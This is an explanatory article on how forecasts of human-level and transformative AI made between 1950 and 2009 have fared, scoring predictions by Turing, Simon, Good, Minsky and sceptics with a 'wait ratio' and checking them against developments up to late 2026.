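# How forecasts of transformative AI made before 2010 have turned out

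## What early forecasters were predicting, and how a forecast can be scored

Between 1950 and 2009, mathematicians, computer scientists, economists, futurists and expert panels published timeline forecasts, which state when a given level of artificial intelligence (AI) will arrive, as a date, a range of years or a probability by some date. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original texts of many of these forecasts for the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, says optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973, when some founders of the field thought AI might take only a couple of decades of work. Most of the forecast dates have passed, but judging the forecasts still takes some care because the forecasters were predicting different things and few of them wrote down what would count as success.

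### Transformative AI and the older targets

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the economy and society is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition comes from Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for Open Philanthropy, so no forecaster before 2010 used the term in this sense. Karnofsky thought the short version left a great deal to judgement and added a longer one, under which any of three developments would do:

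- AI systems that can fill all the necessary functions of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition
- AI systems that can do, unaided and at about the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up the majority of full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of the world's wages
- surveillance, autonomous weapons or other AI-centred technology that itself drives the transition

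The condition about jobs and wages concerns what machines can do at a given price. Employers might take years to adopt such machines, so a machine could satisfy the longer definition well before economic statistics showed anything unusual.

Readers tended to picture a smaller change than Karnofsky meant by "transformative AI". Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* charts six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. These measures changed far more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars.

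Ajeya Cotra later used "transformative AI" to mean AI that makes gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, grow by about 20 to 30 per cent a year, according to Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*. That is roughly ten times the present rate. Output doubles in under three years at 30 per cent growth, compared with more than twenty years at 3 per cent. The industrial revolution also raised growth tenfold, from about 0.1 per cent a year before 1700 to about 1 per cent after 1850.

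*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) has a stricter rule, which counts growth as explosive only if world product exceeds 130 per cent of its highest previous level. This excludes rebounds. If output halved in one year and grew by 40 per cent in the next, it would still be at only 70 per cent of its old peak. The *ETAI White Paper* (2024), which restates Karnofsky's definition for economists, adds that the transition takes much less time than the earlier revolutions did. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses ability instead, and requires unaided machines that do every economically valuable task better than humans, a much higher threshold than Karnofsky's half of the world's wages. Anyone with the statistics can apply the growth definitions, but someone has to judge whether machines meet the ability definitions.

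Most early forecasters predicted, in varying words, human-level AI, meaning a machine that can do the intellectual work of an adult human. The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), now the usual label for something close to this, probably dates only from 1997, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines*. The British mathematician I. J. Good came nearest to the modern idea of transformation when he guessed in 1962 that a machine able to redesign itself would set off an explosive development in science by 1978.

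The developments that early forecasters predicted varied considerably in difficulty. According to Timelines Wiki, Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that by 2000 computers would answer questions in a way nobody could tell from a person's. Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, wrote of machines doing "any work a man can do". In 1965 Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Others, including the panel that the RAND Corporation convened in 1964, predicted when automation would displace a share of the workforce.

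A machine might hold a convincing conversation but be useless in most jobs, or do every ordinary job without matching the best mathematician. Fairly simple machines can put clerks out of work, so a forecast of job losses can come true without anything close to human-level AI. Karnofsky thought that AGI would likely meet his condition on jobs and wages, but that a narrower system could also transform the world, for instance by speeding up scientific research. A forecaster could therefore be wrong about human-level AI but right about the economy, or the reverse.

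### Expired, fulfilled, pending, or too vague

A forecast counts here as fulfilled if the event has happened, whether on time or late. It has expired if the date has passed and the event has not happened, and it is pending if the date is still in the future. A fair number of forecasts fit none of these categories because nobody can say what would have made them true.

Simon forecast in 1957 that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. That forecast was fulfilled thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion in 1997. His forecast about "any work" expired in the 1980s. Timelines Wiki lists Ray Kurzweil's forecasts of 2001 under 2023, 2049 and 2059, and the later two dates are still ahead. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, said in 1977 that the remaining work would take "five to 500 years". His forecast is technically still pending because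 it cannot expire before 2477, but hardly anything could have proved it wrong.

One vague forecast, cited in Muehlhauser (2019), *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, predicted in 1964 that by 2000 automation would have advanced from menial robot services to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". The forecast gives no way to decide whether a chess computer would count, or a program that did well on IQ tests and at nothing else.

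### Resolution, calibration and baselines

Resolving a forecast means deciding, by a stated test, whether the predicted event has happened. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to resolve because carbon dioxide levels can be measured. Another of Muehlhauser's examples is a 1964 forecast of a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. As the internet grew, that forecast came true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means access for thousands, millions or billions of people.

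A loosely worded forecast can still be scored if every reasonable reading gives the same answer, as Muehlhauser points out. Simon's phrase caused no trouble in 1985 because no machine came close to satisfying it on any reading. The readings are starting to give different answers for the machines of 2026, so the wording may be too imprecise for anyone to say when machines finally do what Simon described.

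Even exact forecasts can be hard to check decades later. A study commissioned by Open Philanthropy tried to check a 1967 forecast that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and older in 2000. The study's two sources disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and older.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. A forecaster whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they gave each one a 50 per cent chance, but badly calibrated if they gave each one 90 per cent. To measure calibration, an evaluator groups the forecasts by stated probability *p*, finds the share *f* of each group that came true, and averages (*p* − *f*)² over all the forecasts. A perfect match scores zero. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts, published in 2005, a score of 0.01 meant that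 probabilities and outcomes differed by about ten percentage points on average, since 0.1 squared is 0.01.

The calculation needs many forecasts with probabilities attached, and the forecasters of the 1950s and 1960s gave almost none. Good came about as close as any of them in 1965, when he judged it "more probable than not" that his ultraintelligent machine would be built within the century. The first survey of computer scientists on the question, in 1972, does not seem to have asked how confident they were. A single forecast also shows little about calibration. Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10 per cent chance by 2036, and if it has not arrived by then, that alone will not make the estimate a bad one.

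A baseline forecast is a simple rule, such as "no change" or "the trend continues", that a forecaster's skill can be measured against. Without one, anybody can build a good record by predicting only easy things. Muehlhauser suggests using a poll of educated people taken at the time of the forecast, or a straight line through past data. Tetlock could also compare forecasters with random guessing, because his questions had fixed sets of answers. Guessing would get a two-way question right half the time and a three-way question right a third of the time. Long-range forecasting exercises rarely allow that comparison.

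The obvious baseline for forecasts of human-level AI is to predict that it won't arrive by the given date. This would have been more accurate than every optimistic forecast with a deadline in the twentieth century, which counts against the optimists. But the baseline is limited as a guide to the future, because it would be right every year until human-level AI arrived and would give no warning of the arrival.

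Early forecasters may also have put little effort into their dates if they expected nobody to check them. Muehlhauser found that the people who made or funded even the most prominent long-range studies had apparently never checked how the forecasts turned out.

### The wait ratio

Whether a forecast missed is one thing, and by how much is another. The wait ratio is a simple measure of the size of the miss:

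wait ratio = years the event took, or has taken so far ÷ years the forecaster allowed

A ratio of 1 means the event happened on time, and a ratio below 1 means it happened early. Simon allowed 10 years for his chess forecast to come true and it took 40, so its ratio is 4.

Simon's forecast about "any work" allowed 20 years and remains unfulfilled in 2026. It is usually dated to 1965, the year of the book from which Timelines Wiki takes it, so the ratio of years elapsed to years allowed is at least 61/20, or about 3. Muehlhauser's history dates the forecast to 1960, which moves the deadline back to 1980 and raises the ratio to at least 66/20, or 3.3.

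The ratio is only a lower bound because the predicted event has not happened yet. If a machine that fits Simon's 1965 forecast arrives in 2035, the ratio will be 70/20, or 3.5, and if it arrives in 2065, the ratio will be 5. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Dropping the censored cases and averaging the rest would make forecasters look better than they were, since the longest waits are the most likely to be unfinished.

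The same caution applies to more recent forecasts. One made in 2005 that allowed 20 years has a ratio of only 21/20 in 2026, but Simon's forecast had the same ratio in 1986.

When a forecast gives a range, scoring it requires choosing a date within that range. In 1970 Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, plus or minus ten years. As of 2026, the ratio of the actual wait to the predicted wait is at least 56/24, or 2.3, using the middle of his range, and at least 56/34, or 1.6, using the end of it, 2004. The end date is fairer for judging whether he was wrong, and the middle date is fairer for judging how wrong his best guess was.

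### The yardstick in late 2026

All of these ratios depend on what has happened by now, and for the more ambitious targets people disagree about that.

The most striking result is in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had developed it with the company's model Claude. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several separate checkers had accepted the proof.

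The certificate covers only the proof's validity, not how much of the work the machine did. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". James Maynard, a Fields Medal winner at Oxford, noted that no human yet fully understands the proof.

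ARC-AGI-3 is a test outside mathematics in which an AI agent must explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the test's standard software and 99.9 per cent with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. The lower figure is the better one for comparing models from different companies.

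Customer spending is easier to document, because Anthropic published its accounts before listing its shares in November. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) gives revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) reports $11.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026, up from $787 million a year earlier. At that pace, annual sales would be about $46 billion. The company estimates that knowledge workers, whose work it sees as its market, accounted for more than $40 trillion of economic value in 2025, so those sales would be about 0.1 per cent of that market. Sales understate the work done if AI costs a fraction of a person's wage, and these figures leave out Anthropic's competitors. Still, revenue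 on this scale would add very little to the growth of world product.

Use among large companies has spread further. More than half of the Fortune 500 (the largest American companies) and more than 30 per cent of the Global 2000 (the largest companies worldwide) each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue over twelve months. The number of customers at that level rose from about 950 to more than 11,900 in a year. These shares are a minimum for AI use among large firms, because they leave out smaller accounts and companies that buy only from other suppliers. They can't be used to estimate AI use among all firms, because most firms are small. Spending is also concentrated, with five customers accounting for about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

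By the growth definitions, transformative AI has not arrived. A revised version of *The Economics of p(doom)* cites a 2026 claim that AGI is already here, but still places the transformative economic effects in the future. Anthropic's prospectus does too. In *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*, Saini and Wang (2026) quote the company's belief that AI will rapidly transform every sector in ways "greater than the impact of industrialization, electricity, semiconductors and the internet". This forecast, made by a company selling shares, is very close to Karnofsky's definition.

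Whether general AI has arrived is more contested. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era" and said that for him personally "we're there", and Jensen Huang, head of the chip-maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society observed that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. Such claims can be as vague as the forecasts of 1964. Australian specialists disputed that AGI had arrived in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Musser (2026) remarks in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term has drifted from its technical meaning.

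Two days after the Riemann announcement, Elon Musk went further and wrote that undeniable superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he named no model and offered no specific evidence. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to do so with about 20 hours of practice, and that robots cannot do what an untrained eight-year-old can.

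LeCun's objection is decisive against "any work a man can do", because driving and handling things are work. It is much weaker against Good's ultraintelligent machine, which only had to excel at intellectual activities. But the machine had to excel at all of them, and a proof in number theory, however remarkable, covers only one. The wait ratio for Good's 1965 forecast, which allowed 35 years, is therefore still rising unless one accepts Musk's claim, in which case it closes at 61/35, or about 1.7.

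## Dated predictions by individual researchers, 1950 to 1973

### Turing's storage and Turing's game

Alan Turing predicted much less in 1950 than Good or Simon did later. His *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* described an imitation game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and has to say which is which. He believed that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits to play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. Timelines Wiki greatly overstates this forecast by saying that nobody would be able to tell the machine's answers from a person's.

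Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments, but he did calculate roughly how much storage a machine would need to play the imitation game. Estimates of the brain's capacity ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He favoured the low end and supposed that most of it was used to store visual impressions, so he would have been surprised if the game needed more than 10⁹ digits, about half the capacity of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The Manchester computer he was using held about 165,000, roughly one six-thousandth as much. He saw little need for faster machines and thought engineers would probably provide the storage.

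The remaining problem was programming. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he calculated that sixty people working at that rate could finish the job in fifty years if none of their work was discarded. For a quicker method, he proposed building a simple machine like a child's mind and then educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. His friend Robin Gandy later described the paper as propaganda meant to persuade philosophers and scientists to take computers seriously, so Turing may have chosen the date partly to encourage people to start the work.

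Computers reached the memory size Turing specified, 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes), earlier than he predicted. The Cray-2 supercomputer of 1985 had more than ten times that much main memory, which gives a wait ratio of at most 35/50, or 0.7. By 2000 an ordinary home computer had about as much memory as Turing specified.

The predicted performance took longer to achieve. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, had each interrogator talk for five minutes with either a person or a program and then judge which it was. Interrogators judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time. They judged ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's statements back into questions, to be human 22 per cent of the time, and real people only 67 per cent of the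 time.

Those interrogators had only one player to judge, whereas Turing's would have compared two. In Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), interrogators held two five-minute conversations side by side, one with a person and one with a program, and then chose which one they thought was the person. The experimenters randomised the pairings, registered their plan in advance and tested two separate groups, students and paid online participants.

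| Program | Instructions | Share of games in which interrogators picked it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | play a specific human character | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | play a specific human character | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | no character | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | no character | 36% |
| ELIZA | (fixed rules) | 23% |
| GPT-4o | no character | 21% |

Turing's threshold in these terms is 30 per cent, so four of the six entries clear it, and GPT-4.5 scored higher than the real people when it was given a character to play. Giving a program a character seems fair under Turing's rules, because he expected a good machine to avoid giving itself away by making deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. If success is dated to 2025, the wait was 75 years against the 50 he predicted, a wait ratio of 1.5.

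An earlier date, 2014, is possible and would bring the ratio down to 1.3. That year the University of Reading announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had fooled 33 per cent of its judges. But the program posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy writing in a second language, which excused a lot of strange answers. The threshold is also rather low, since ELIZA, which does not understand the conversation at all, came within seven points of it.

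Turing's forecast has not yet been proved right if its two parts are read together. He thought 10⁹ binary digits would be enough to play the game. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, which at 16 binary digits each take up about 6.5 × 10¹² digits, some 6,500 times as many as he predicted. Perhaps a much smaller program could do it, but Jones and Bergen did not test one. Turing was closer on method. As he expected, developers now train their systems instead of writing out all the behaviour by hand, and they understand rather little of what goes on inside.

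Turing also predicted that by the end of the century educated people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Many people speak this way in 2026, but anyone who does so in front of philosophers or AI researchers should still expect to be contradicted. The forecast has expired, with a ratio of at least 1.5.

### The Dartmouth proposal

Five years after Turing's paper, four American researchers sought funding for ten people to spend two months at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956 trying to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. The four were John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester, who had designed IBM's 701 computer, and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory.

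In a case study in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) think the proposal would have looked good to a reader in 1955. The organisers had built computers and programming languages, divided the problem sensibly, and knew that a machine could not simply search through every possibility. Computers were already doing mathematics that only highly skilled people could do, and there was no strong reason to suspect that ordinary English would be harder. The main reason for doubt at the time was that the IBM 701 had only 73,728 bits of memory, so anyone who expected it to think had to assume that most of the brain's processing was wasted.

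Armstrong and his co-authors nevertheless call the predictions very wrong, and say that the tasks remained unfinished in 2014. This seems harsh given the wording. The organisers thought that a "significant advance" was possible on "one or more" of the problems, a much smaller promise than solving them all. If the deadline for machines to use language was the end of that summer, and GPT-4 met the target in 2023, the wait ratio would be about 400, but none of the organisers can have meant such a deadline. The forecast as worded is too vague to score, because one good program would arguably have been enough to fulfil it.

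There was one good program, the Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw had written to look for proofs in symbolic logic. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. According to Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children*, one of its proofs was more elegant than the original. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* declined a short article that listed the program as a co-author.

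### Simon and Newell's four predictions

Simon drew much larger conclusions from this work in a speech at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. Simon and Newell (1958) published the speech as *Heuristic Problem Solving*. They distinguished well-structured problems, for which a known calculation gives the answer, from ill-structured ones, which take up most of an executive's day, such as drafting a policy on sick leave. Computers had so far handled only the first kind. The Logic Theorist used heuristics, rules of thumb that often lead to a solution without guaranteeing one, and they thought this approach could allow computers to solve ill-structured problems too.

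They listed other encouraging cases: a program that learned to tell the letter A from the letter O, another that designed small electric motors, one that played checkers fairly well, and a computer at the University of Illinois that composed music in the style of Palestrina. They also warned that "examples of successful computer programs for heuristic problem solving are still very few". They then made four predictions for the next ten years.

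**Chess.** The forecast was that a computer would be the world's chess champion by 1967 "unless the rules bar it from competition". Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* includes the recollection of an audience member who had read about the program behind the forecast and laughed, because he knew too much about chess. In 1970, Monty Newborn was organising the first tournament for chess computers, according to the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Monty Newborn* (2013). IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997. The chess authorities never gave it the title, but most people would accept that the match settled the question, so the wait ratio is 4.

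Much of the delay came from the number of positions a chess program has to consider. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead, two for each side, means considering 30⁴, or 810,000, positions. Looking eight ahead means about 656 billion. Programmers found ways to limit this "combinatorial explosion" by skipping hopeless lines, but Deep Blue still relied on special chips that examined around 200 million positions a second, and no one in 1957 could have built anything like them.

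**Mathematics.** The forecasters predicted that a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". They said that their own program discovered proofs and did not merely verify them, so a machine that only checks cases presumably would not fulfil the prediction. On that reading, the 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem does not count, because Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken devised the argument and used a computer to check the cases.

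The first serious candidate is from 1996. EQP, a program that William McCune wrote at Argonne National Laboratory, proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that people had failed to solve since the 1930s. The program found the proof itself, and people could follow and check the steps. Counting this proof gives a ratio of 39/10, or 3.9. Whether the theorem was important is a matter of taste, and few mathematicians outside logic and algebra were waiting for a proof.

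Results from 2025 and 2026 are more impressive, though some do not fit the forecast. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but contest problems are not new theorems. The contest's own graders marked Google DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI had former medallists mark its work. Also in 2025, AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the standard 1969 method. Anyone can check that result by multiplying out the terms, but it is an improved method of calculation and, as a theorem, fairly modest.

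The Riemann hypothesis is clearly important. Independent checkers have confirmed that its November 2026 proof is valid, but the account of Claude's share in the proof comes from Levent Alpöge, whose employer makes the model. If that share was large enough, the ratio is 69/10, or 6.9. The forecast came true 29 years late if one gives more weight to "discover", or 59 years late if more to "important".

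**Music.** Simon and Newell predicted that critics would accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value. One competent judge had already found the Illinois compositions "aesthetically interesting", so they may have thought this was nearly achieved. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon mistook a piece by David Cope's composing program for a genuine work by Bach. That is suggestive, but the audience was not a panel of critics, and Simon and Newell may not have had imitation of Bach in mind. The prediction can't be scored because they named no critics and no standard.

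**Psychology.** The forecast was that most psychological theories would take the form of computer programs or, in the full wording that Gigerenzer and Goldstein give, of "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs". Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) ends the quotation at "qualitative statements". With that ending, almost any theory written in sentences would count towards the forecast. The full version has expired. Psychologists do write computer models of memory, perception and choice, and Simon himself went on treating programs as theories, but most theories in the subject still take other forms, so the ratio is at least 6.9.

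Simon and Newell also said in the speech that machines would handle problems across the whole range of the human mind "in a visible future". They put no date on this, so it has no ratio, although people often quote it as though the ten years applied to it too.

### Good's moving date

I. J. Good argued from biology and cost. In a 1959 report that Muehlhauser reproduces, he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", if anyone managed to build one within a century. That is about 13 to 30 years, or 1972 to 1989. He thought people could then set the machine to design a better one.

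In 1962 Good argued from evolution, which spent billions of years producing a human baby but only the last million or so in human form. He concluded that most of the difficulty must lie in reaching the earlier stages, and that building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard would overcome most of it. A machine equivalent to a baby would cost many times more, and one equivalent to a baby Newton only slightly more again, after which only education would remain. Good put the date at 1978 and the cost at 10 to the power 8.7 dollars, give or take one in the exponent, which is about $500 million with a range from $50 million to $5 billion.

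*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which most writers date to 1965, opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine". Most of the paper concerns how a machine might represent meaning and recall information, using groups of brain cells as a model. This material gives little basis for expecting an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the century.

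Good's best guesses were 1979, then 1978, then some time before 2001, then 1994. The wait ratio is at least 67/20, or 3.4, for the 1959 guess and at least 64/16, or 4, for the 1962 guess. For the looser 1965 forecast it is 1.7. Good was unusual in giving margins of error, and he pushed the date back as evidence came in, but the target was not reached within any range he gave. The 1959 forecast is a little weaker than the others because a "really useful" artificial brain need not surpass anyone. A generous reader might say that such machines now exist, in which case the forecast came true more than thirty years after the end of his range.

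### Simon's twenty years and Minsky's generation

Simon's forecast that machines would be capable within twenty years of "doing any work that a man can do" came from the same programme of research as the 1957 speech. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon had human-level AI in mind, because Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs. But people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines are able to do all of them, so the technical claim is as strong as it sounds. The ratio is 3 if the claim is dated to 1965 and 3.3 if it is dated to 1960.

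Minsky was more careful at first. In 1961 Minsky, who died in 2016, said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within a lifetime, a prediction that the "may" makes hard to falsify. By 1967 he had dropped the hedge. Machines were playing games, learning to play games, handling abstract mathematics and dealing with ordinary language, and he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". He also expected researchers to have "substantially solved" the problem of artificial intelligence within that generation.

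People tend to repeat Minsky's claim that the problem would be solved and leave out his claim about compartments of intellect, which can be checked. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. Few compartments of intellect were inside the machine's realm in those years. A program could beat Kasparov but could not follow a newspaper story. The claim is much easier to defend in 2026, when one system can write, translate, program, and do research mathematics at some level. If the forecast is counted as fulfilled this year, the ratio of actual to predicted time is between 2.0 and 2.4. If the important compartments are still missing, those figures are a minimum.

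A much less accurate forecast is often attributed to Minsky. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, published in *Life* magazine, Darrach (1970) wrote that Minsky had told him "with quiet certitude" that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being was three to eight years away. The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and within months of reaching that level its powers would be incalculable. Taken at face value, the forecast has a ratio of at least 7 if measured against eight years, and nearly 19 if measured against three.

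Minsky denied the quotation in Darrach's article and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot in the article and spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context, and that Darrach had described demonstrations he never saw. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, Shakey, and called Turing "Ronald". He claimed Shakey was ready to explore the moon for months unaided, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. These errors make the quotation too unreliable to score, and any list of failed predictions that includes it should also include Minsky's denial.

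The denial does not show that Minsky was cautious, though. He later said that he had shared McCarthy's view at the time, that a serious effort would take between four and four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing that range is from 1981. That view fits badly with Minsky's 1967 text, in which he was convinced that one generation would be enough.

### Dreyfus, Lighthill and other sceptics

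Sceptics made predictions too. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no training in AI, compared AI research to alchemy in a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation and expanded the attack into a 1972 book, *What Computers Can't Do*. He had noticed that researchers repeatedly had an early success, made large claims, ran into difficulties and went quiet. He expected the optimism of 1965 to end the same way, and it had done so by the early to mid-1970s.

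Dreyfus also thought that computers could not deal with the ambiguity of ordinary language, which people resolve using context and unconscious processes. Armstrong and colleagues find him "astoundingly prescient", and right for the right reasons. His account of language held for decades as a description of programs that follow hand-written rules. The broader claim that computers could not handle ambiguity had begun to look doubtful by 2011, when IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and it is hard to defend given the conversations in the Jones and Bergen experiments.

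Dreyfus's most definite predictions turned out worst. He wrote that "the boundary may be near" and that nothing could be done directly towards building intelligent machines, except perhaps, in the long run, with something other than digital computers. Deep Blue was a digital computer, and so are the machines that run Claude and GPT-4.5. He had also thought decent computer chess was far away, but in 1967 he lost a game to a program called Mac Hack. Muehlhauser partly defends him, noting that he often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed by the methods of the time. On that narrower reading he was mostly right, but a reader in 1965 who took his words literally would have wrongly expected progress to stop.

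Mortimer Taube, a librarian who attacked the field in 1961, was an early sceptic, but his arguments were poor. He held that Gödel's theorem ruled out machine intelligence. The theorem shows that any sufficiently powerful and consistent system of logic contains statements it cannot prove, but Turing had already pointed out in 1950 that nobody had shown the human intellect to be free of such limits. Taube also thought machines could not translate because translation needs intuition. Machine translation was bad for a long time, but his argument deserves little credit for predicting that.

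James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council in *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* (1973). He reported that no part of AI had produced the major impact its founders had promised. He blamed the combinatorial explosion, which made programs that worked on small problems hopeless on large ones unless their programmers supplied a great deal of human knowledge about the subject. He expected the useful parts of AI to join either practical automation or the study of the brain over the next twenty-five years, and saw little future for the general-purpose robots that were supposed to connect them. The British government used the report to justify ending support for AI research at all but two universities.

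His point about human knowledge held up well. The commercial successes of the 1980s were expert systems, which contained specialists' rules for one narrow job. One of them was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The predicted break-up did not happen. AI was still a recognisable field in 1998 and is now an enormous one. His doubts about generality held for about half a century in software, and they still hold for robots if Yann LeCun is right that no robot can do what an untrained eight-year-old can.

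Claude Shannon was probably the most accurate of those who urged caution. In 1961 he said that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different kind of machine, in which no single component had a describable job and groups of them worked together. The systems that now handle language well are artificial neural networks, which spread each function over a vast number of components much as he described, although they are a new kind of program running on ordinary digital chips rather than a new kind of machine. In 1963 he expected remarkable advances from heuristic programming in the next ten or twenty years, which expert systems roughly bear out. He expected nothing spectacular from imitating networks of nerve cells within a decade or two, barring a breakthrough in neurophysiology, and spectacular results in fact took decades longer than that.

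### Generalising from early success

The usual explanation for the failed forecasts is that researchers solved some small problems quickly and assumed the large ones would follow at the same pace. A 1982 *Fortune* article, which Muehlhauser quotes, calls this the "first-step fallacy". Many early researchers had a particular reason to assume this, because they believed that a few principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour, so anyone who understood expert chess would also understand thinking in general.

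Deep Blue is good evidence against the belief that chess is the core of intelligence. It played better than any person but could do nothing else, and the methods that made it strong did not lead to machines that could hold a conversation. If the belief had been right, Simon and Newell's other forecasts should have come true at about the same time.

The explanation fits those two men best. They explicitly based their predictions on recent programs and the speed of progress, and admitted that there were only a few such programs. It fits Minsky in 1967 nearly as well, because he went from listing what machines had begun to do to predicting what they would finish doing within a generation.

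Generalising from early successes in AI explains the other forecasts less easily. Turing had only one small experiment with a child machine to generalise from, and he did not consider it a real success. He reasoned instead from storage and programming time, and Good reasoned from evolution. The Dartmouth organisers wrote before there was much AI, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest they were extrapolating from their success at other kinds of problem, which is a related but broader mistake. Each of them underestimated how much there was to learn or specify before a machine could do what people do without effort, an error they could have made without any early success.

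The wait ratios partly reflect how long each forecaster allowed. A thirty-year delay gives a ratio of 4 on a ten-year forecast but only 1.6 on a fifty-year one. Although the ratios appear to show that the people who generalised from programs did worst, counting the years after the deadline gives a different result.

| Forecast | Years allowed | Outcome by late 2026 | Wait ratio | Years late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
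| Turing 1950, conversation | 50 | fulfilled 2025 | 1.5 | 25 |
| Simon and Newell 1957, chess | 10 | fulfilled 1997 | 4 | 30 |
| Simon and Newell 1957, theorem | 10 | fulfilled 1996 or 2026 | 3.9 or 6.9 | 29 or 59 |
| Simon and Newell 1957, psychology | 10 | expired | at least 6.9 | at least 59 |
| Simon 1960, any work | 20 | expired | at least 3.3 | at least 46 |
| Good 1965, ultraintelligent machine | 35 | expired, unless Musk is right | at least 1.7 | at least 26 |
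| Minsky 1967, few compartments | 25 to 30 | disputed | at least 2.0 to 2.4 | at least 29 to 34 |

By this measure, Turing's forecast about conversation was only five years better than the chess forecast, which people have mocked for much longer. His did better mainly because he allowed more time. The figures don't show whether he had better reasons, and the targets differ so much in difficulty that the order of the rows means little.

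The explanation is harder to apply to Shannon. He helped to organise Dartmouth and surveyed much the same programs as Simon and Minsky, but concluded that most of the work was experimental, with "many dry holes, a few gushers". So early success did not make a short timeline inevitable. Researchers who shared his doubts may also have had less reason to publish a date, in which case the famous forecasts make the mistake look more common than it was.

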